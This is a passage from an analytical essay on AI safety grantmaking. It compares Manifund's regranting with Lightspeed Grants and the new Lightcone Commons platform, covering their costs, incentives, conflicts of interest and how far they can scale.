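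Strong central control can also go wrong. Habryka says the Survival and Flourishing Fund recently blocked all speculation grants to advocacy groups, although about 25 had been expecting money. He guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million. He gave it as a reason for building a competing platform, so he isn't neutral.

### Copying and criticism

Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* counts it as an advantage that Weinberg and Kidd funded Timaeus because Hubinger endorsed it. Following someone else's endorsement can save a regrantor time, but it makes support look broader than it is. Richardson would have been happier with the Epoch regrant if several regrantors had backed it, as they did Timaeus, because he counted that as agreement among experts. But two of the four Timaeus backers followed Hubinger, and a third, Marcus Abramovitch, had said he couldn't judge the mathematics.

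Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad, and an expert is twice as likely to endorse a good project as a bad one. Four independent endorsements raise the odds that the project is good to 16 to 1, but if three of the four experts just copy the first, the odds rise only to 2 to 1.

Gleave seems to have been aware of this. When he gave Timaeus $50,000, he asked others not to defer to him about its research, which he hadn't had time to evaluate in depth. But he also sometimes relied on other people's enthusiasm. He was skeptical of the research direction of two researchers moving to Montreal, but gave them $10,000 partly because enough people were excited about it.

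In the 2025 cycle, 25 of the 88 funded projects had more than one regrantor, and those 25 projects received about 65% of the money. Four regrantors each gave about $10,000 to the AI oversight group Transluce in March 2026, and three each gave about $5,000 to the team behind the AI 2027 forecast in May 2025. Equal amounts in the same month suggest that the regrantors copied each other or agreed to share the cost, but they may also have independently liked the same projects. Kidd or Chen, who both make many small regrants, backed 23 of the 25 projects, so much of the overlap comes from them.

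The public record also leans toward praise, because regrantors explain the grants they make but usually not the ones they refuse. Some voice doubts about projects they fund, as Gleave did about SaferAI. Criticizing a project someone else favors can be more awkward. In a newsletter soon after the launch, Chen praised the "stellar track record" of Holly Elmore, who wanted money to organize a movement for a moratorium on frontier AI.

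A commenter who liked Elmore objected that such one-sided praise was inappropriate in a request for funding. Another found the objection unnecessarily aggressive. A third wrote that hype made them less likely to fund the projects, because they didn't know Manifund's record well enough to defer to it. Elmore herself thought the objection was valid and important.

Manifund's own criticism is gentle. Before discussing the three grants that were poor fits, Chen thanked the regrantors and insisted that the grants weren't bad in themselves. Manifund's 2026 list of people it wants as regrantors includes Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Gleave. Inviting them back is defensible, since one doubtful grant doesn't prove poor judgment, but Manifund also relies on their goodwill.

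There are few independent critics to make up for this. Apart from comments on forum posts, the most detailed criticism comes from Manifund's own staff and from Habryka, whose organization has received regrants. Regrantors have explained many individual decisions, but none seems to have published a full account of what it was like to have a budget.

### Who is outside the network?

Many of the people in the program are connected through MATS. Kidd runs it, Hubinger mentored the founder of Timaeus there, and Hobbhahn did research there before he started Apollo. On Manifund, Tristan Hume, who had helped fund Apollo, praised MATS and cited Hobbhahn as an example of its success. Hobbhahn then became a regrantor. At least three of the ten regrantors announced in 2025 came from organizations that had received regrants. Manifund sees choosing them as rewarding people with good records, but it also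 gives more influence to people whom earlier regrantors already knew.

Choosing people from more countries doesn't automatically solve this. A commenter at the launch said that none of the regrantors seemed to be from Africa or Latin America. Abramovitch replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what he chose to fund. Renan Araujo, who joined a week later, was a more promising addition because he had contacts across Southeast Asia, India and South America.

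Some grants do support work far from the usual centers. Kidd has given $1,609 to AI Safety Nepal and $5,000 for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus, in Sydney, but wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the group. Distance from San Francisco is therefore a poor measure of whether regrantors look beyond people they or their colleagues know.

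The conflict-of-interest notes often record how well a regrantor knew the recipient, so someone could use them to work out how much of the money from all 331 regrants went to strangers. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

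## What did the programs cost to run, and can they grow?

Lightspeed Grants paid each of its five evaluators $20,000. Habryka later estimated that the round had also taken about eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it his own. He estimated that Lightcone would need roughly $500,000 a year to keep running such rounds.

The evaluators' pay came to $100,000, or about 1% of the $9.62 million they recommended. Staff time is harder to price because Habryka takes no salary. He donates more to Lightcone than it would pay him, so a salary would only raise his taxes. But he estimates that an extra year of his time is worth about $700,000 to the organization. The table uses that figure for him and an assumed $150,000 a year for anyone else.

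| Whose eight months? | Total cost, with evaluators' pay | Share of awards |
|---|---|---|
| Other staff only | $200,000 | 2.1% |
| Half Habryka, half other staff | $383,000 | 4.0% |
| Habryka only | $567,000 | 5.9% |

The middle row is probably the closest estimate. If the round had stayed at the $5 million Habryka first announced, the same work would have cost nearly 8% of the awards, because somebody would still have had to read about 600 requests. Habryka also thought the round had distracted the rest of Lightcone, but he didn't try to put a dollar figure on that.

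Applicants also spent perhaps 600 to 1,200 hours writing the 600 requests, assuming each took the one to two hours that Lightspeed Grants promised. About five sixths of that time went into requests that received no funding.

### Manifund's 5% and the regrantors' time

Manifund asks donors to its 2026 program to contribute 5% to its operating budget, which helps pay the staff who check grants, sign agreements and send the money. On a $2 million program, that is about $100,000, or roughly one modest salary. The 5% may not cover all operating costs, since Manifund has also applied for separate operating grants in the past.

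The running costs don't include the regrantors' time, which they give for free. If all 13 regrantors had followed Manifund's guideline of five hours a month through the 15 months of the 2025 cycle, they would have worked 975 hours, or nearly seven hours per regrant. At $100 an hour, that time is worth $97,500, about another 5% of the money they gave away. At $300 an hour, which may be more realistic for senior AI researchers, it is worth 15%. Actual hours must have varied a lot, since Hobbhahn planned to spend less than five minutes on each grant.

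With time priced at $100 an hour, regranting costs about ten cents per dollar awarded, compared with two to six cents at Lightspeed. But Manifund's costs come to about $2,200 per funded project, while Lightspeed's come to between $2,100 and $6,000 per award. Lightspeed looks cheaper per dollar mainly because its awards were much larger, so a grantmaker who wants a low overhead percentage has an incentive to make bigger grants.

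### Why Lightspeed ran only once

Habryka found donors willing to give $9.6 million to applicants, but not enough money to pay for choosing which applicants to fund. When someone asked why Lightspeed hadn't returned, he said funding was one of the big bottlenecks. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would support only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and that support ended soon afterwards.

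FTX's bankruptcy estate was also suing Lightcone, and Habryka said the lawsuit didn't combine very well with distributing millions of dollars. He didn't say why, but one likely reason is that donors would hesitate to send large sums through an organization that might soon owe money to FTX's creditors.

Habryka was interested in starting again but unsure that he could sustain it. His next program charges 5% of awards. The same charge on the 2023 awards would have raised $481,000, close to the annual sum he thought he needed.

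### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026, a platform where many donors can fund projects together. It uses a version of the S-Process, with a round every three months. Funders pay fees of 2% for evaluators and 3% for the platform on top of their grants, according to his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*. The largest funders get a discount.

Funders rank evaluators much as evaluators rank projects. A funder might follow Alice's recommendations until they seem no better than Bob's, then follow both until Carol's look just as good. Funders can also add projects directly to their own rankings or bring in an evaluator they already trust.

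Several of the changes respond to problems that Lightspeed had in 2023.

| Lightspeed in 2023 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|
| no steady income for running rounds | 5% fee |
| one round, with one deadline | quarterly rounds and rolling applications |
| evaluators split shared costs equally | evaluators and funders split them in proportion to budgets |
| fast grants depended on SFF's speculation grantors | any funder can appoint direct grantors |
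| applicants applied to each fund separately | Lightcone imports applications from Manifund, the LTFF and the site grantmaking.ai |
| evaluators worked from a pool of applicants | evaluators can recommend anyone |
| no published list of grants from Lightspeed itself | a report on the first round |

The new rule for splitting the cost of a grant mostly helps small donors. Suppose one funder has $500,000, another has $50,000, and both want a project to get $44,000. Under Lightspeed's rule, each would pay $22,000, which is 44% of the smaller budget. Under the new rule, they would pay $40,000 and $4,000, or 8% of each budget. This makes donor chicken less of a problem for small donors but more of one for large donors, since the large funder could now save $40,000 instead of $22,000 by hiding its interest.

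Direct grantors are the new version of venture grantors. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $30,000, $10,000 of that award goes back into the grantor's budget and the project gets the remaining $20,000. A grantor who backs only projects that are certain to win in the next round will never run out of money, but will add nothing except speed. Habryka therefore encourages funders to give more to grantors who make excellent choices, and to repay part of the cost when a choice narrowly misses.

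For everyone else, the new platform is slower than Lightspeed, whose revised timetable meant a wait of 39 to 69 days. An applicant who met the first deadline, August 22, could expect a decision around October 22 and money within another month. Someone who applied a day late would wait about five months for a decision. Lightcone Commons claims that charities typically wait six months or more for an answer, so even the slow route may be faster than usual. Habryka wants most successful applicants to get at least some money from a direct grantor within one or two weeks, but he limited direct grants in the first round.

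Sharing applications could help the most, because Lightspeed's algorithm couldn't coordinate with funds outside the round. Now the LTFF and the ARM Fund, another AI safety fund, are each putting about $2 million into the first round, alongside Tallinn, Moskovitz and some smaller donors. An applicant can reach all of these funders with one form, and the funders can split the cost of a project they all like. Other funds are joining too. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a fund sponsored by Ought, a nonprofit, and those applications are also considered in the main round.

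Evaluators may lose some independence on the new platform. Habryka kept SFF's evaluators out of Lightspeed, but in 2026 Zvi is an evaluator for both SFF and the new platform. By default, evaluators can see each other's rankings, and in later rounds they will be able to read many of their colleagues' old comments about an applicant. That saves work, but one person's bad impression could hurt an applicant's chances in several rounds.

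Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Lightcone has since settled the grants and published a report on them, according to Lightcone Commons. If the round was as large as he expected, the platform fee brought in up to $450,000–750,000, roughly what he had wanted for a year of Lightspeed. One reader of Zvi's post found it odd for Lightcone to coordinate other people's giving when it had so often seemed close to bankruptcy.

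### Paying evaluators by the dollar

An evaluator on the platform must direct $1 million to earn the $20,000 that Lightspeed paid. One who directs $100,000 earns only $2,000. Habryka estimates the work takes at least 60 to 80 hours in the first round, so that evaluator would earn about $25 to $33 an hour.

This gives evaluators a reason to explain themselves well, since funders read their explanations before choosing whom to follow. It also rewards evaluators for agreeing with rich donors. The 2% fee could create the kind of bad incentives that Chen hoped to avoid by not paying Manifund's regrantors. At least one evaluator offered to pass the fee on to grantees for the first round.

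Donors also have to put in time. Habryka suggests about ten hours for a funder who needs to decide which evaluators to trust, and about 50 for one who wants to choose projects directly. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator might need only two or three hours. That will appeal to busy employees of AI companies, but they must already know someone with good judgment.

### How much money is coming?

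Both organizations are preparing for donations from people who have become rich from AI. Zvi expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Nobody knows how much of the money will reach AI safety, or when.

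Coefficient Giving, the largest existing funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 70 times what Manifund's regrantors had given away since 2023. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Besides the Resolution grant, its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

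Manifund's plans are much smaller. It wanted $2 million to repeat its 2025 program in 2026, or $5 million to expand it. The regrantors' starting budgets in the larger plan add up to $4 million, which would leave up to $1 million for those who did well. Manifund doesn't seem to have announced how much it raised.

### What grows easily

Manifund argues that regranting is easier to expand than a foundation. A foundation has to hire, train and manage people, and trust them with large decisions. Manifund can give someone $50,000, see what they do with it, and give them more if the grants look good. It expects it can grow well beyond $5 million.

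Manifund's regranting program hasn't grown so far. It had about as many regrantors in the 2025 cycle as in 2023, and both groups gave away about $2 million. That may be because donors offered no more money, so whether the program can grow remains largely untested. Good regrantors can also become harder to keep. Manifund points out that Joel Becker began as a regrantor in 2023 and joined METR's technical staff in 2025. This is a success for Manifund's aim of developing people, but someone with a demanding job has less time to look for projects.

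Even if recruiting is easy, small grants can distribute only so much money. The 2025 regrantors gave away about $122,000 each per year. At that rate, about 8,200 regrantors would be needed to distribute the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. About 80 could distribute $10 million a year, which seems achievable. Regranting could grow several times and still handle only a small fraction of the field's money, unless regrantors start making much larger grants, which Manifund has criticized them for doing.

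Lightcone Commons can take larger sums, since its evaluators can recommend grants of any size. But Habryka personally selects every evaluator whom a funder doesn't bring along. Each funder also has to approve its own final list of grants, and whenever one changes its list or budget, the others can respond. If they keep making changes without settling, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove a funder. He thinks he will very rarely need to remove anyone, which is probably right with a handful of funders, but with 50 the last week of a round could be tedious.

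### What doesn't

Vetting is already under strain. In SFF's 2026 round, Zvi had more than 200 applications to consider and was supposed to spend 30 hours on the job, which is less than nine minutes per application even with no time set aside for meetings or writing. He spent more time than that, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Better software, including AI tools, helped, and he saw plenty of room for further gains.

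On Habryka's platform, a screening team reads every application first, and evaluators can then ignore subjects they don't know, as Zvi plans to do. This makes the work manageable, but Habryka has also dropped the requirement that every application get a full evaluation. Unusual proposals are part of the reason for having many evaluators, but one that falls outside everyone's interests may never get past the first reading.

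The fees don't help here because they grow with the amount of money granted, not the amount of reading. Evaluators share $200 for a $10,000 grant and $20,000 for a $1 million grant. If one application in six succeeds, as at Lightspeed, the $200 comes to about $33 per application, or 20 minutes of their combined time at $100 an hour. Evaluators who read small applications carefully are therefore accepting low pay or relying on fees from large grants.

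Payments have the same problem. The platform's 3% comes to $300 on a $10,000 grant, and someone still has to check the recipient, draw up an agreement and send the money. Habryka has found it almost impossible to send grants to Russia or India, so an evaluator with excellent contacts in Bangalore may be unable to fund anyone there.

People disagree about whether good projects are scarce. Manifund writes that good opportunities are lacking for the money everyone expects. Zvi found much better opportunities in SFF's 2026 round than before, and would have been happy to see his choices get vastly more than the round could give. Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them. These views are compatible if existing organizations could use a lot more money but few people are ready to start new ones. Coefficient Giving seems to see it this way, since it has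 launched Project Tailwind to find founders, especially among staff at AI companies.

Large grants may also make small ones less useful. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for talent. A researcher who would have needed a $50,000 regrant in 2023 may now get a better-paid job at one of those organizations, leaving regrantors with fewer people to discover.

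A pseudonymous evaluator on Lightcone Commons sees the opposite problem, with many of the best cheap projects going unfunded while prestigious ones get huge sums. The evaluator expected to recommend mostly grants under $50,000 and was hoping for a bigger budget, so they had a stake in this view. But if large funders keep moving toward $20 million grants, someone has to review the small requests, and regrantors are well placed to do it.

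### Who checks the checkers?

More people with budgets also means more conflicts of interest to track. The same pseudonymous evaluator was willing to fund friends and past collaborators, though not romantic partners. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worried that the field was returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022. Young had heard that groups of friends used to put on a show for regrantors, and that at least one regrantor had funded people they found attractive. These stories are secondhand, and outsiders had little chance of checking them because the Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private.

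Young wanted someone to investigate large funders, including SFF and Lightcone Commons, and suggested betting markets on whether evaluators would fail to declare an important conflict of interest. Chen replied that the major errors of 2022 were omissions. If so, the field mainly needs more grantmakers. If Young is right, each new group of grantmakers needs some independent scrutiny, and neither Manifund's 5% nor Lightcone's appears to include money for that.

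### If the money stops

The boom could also end. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude, and would personally have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily invested in AI, so their giving could fall along with that of AI company employees. He also collected a less worried comment, that funding would be worth much less after such a crash anyway.

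If donations fell, Manifund would have fairly little to dismantle, because its regrantors have other jobs. Lightcone's fees would fall along with the donations. With four $20 million rounds a year, the full 3% fee brings in $2.4 million, and an 80% drop in donations would leave $480,000. That is almost what Habryka once wanted for running Lightspeed, but it would now have to cover four rounds a year.
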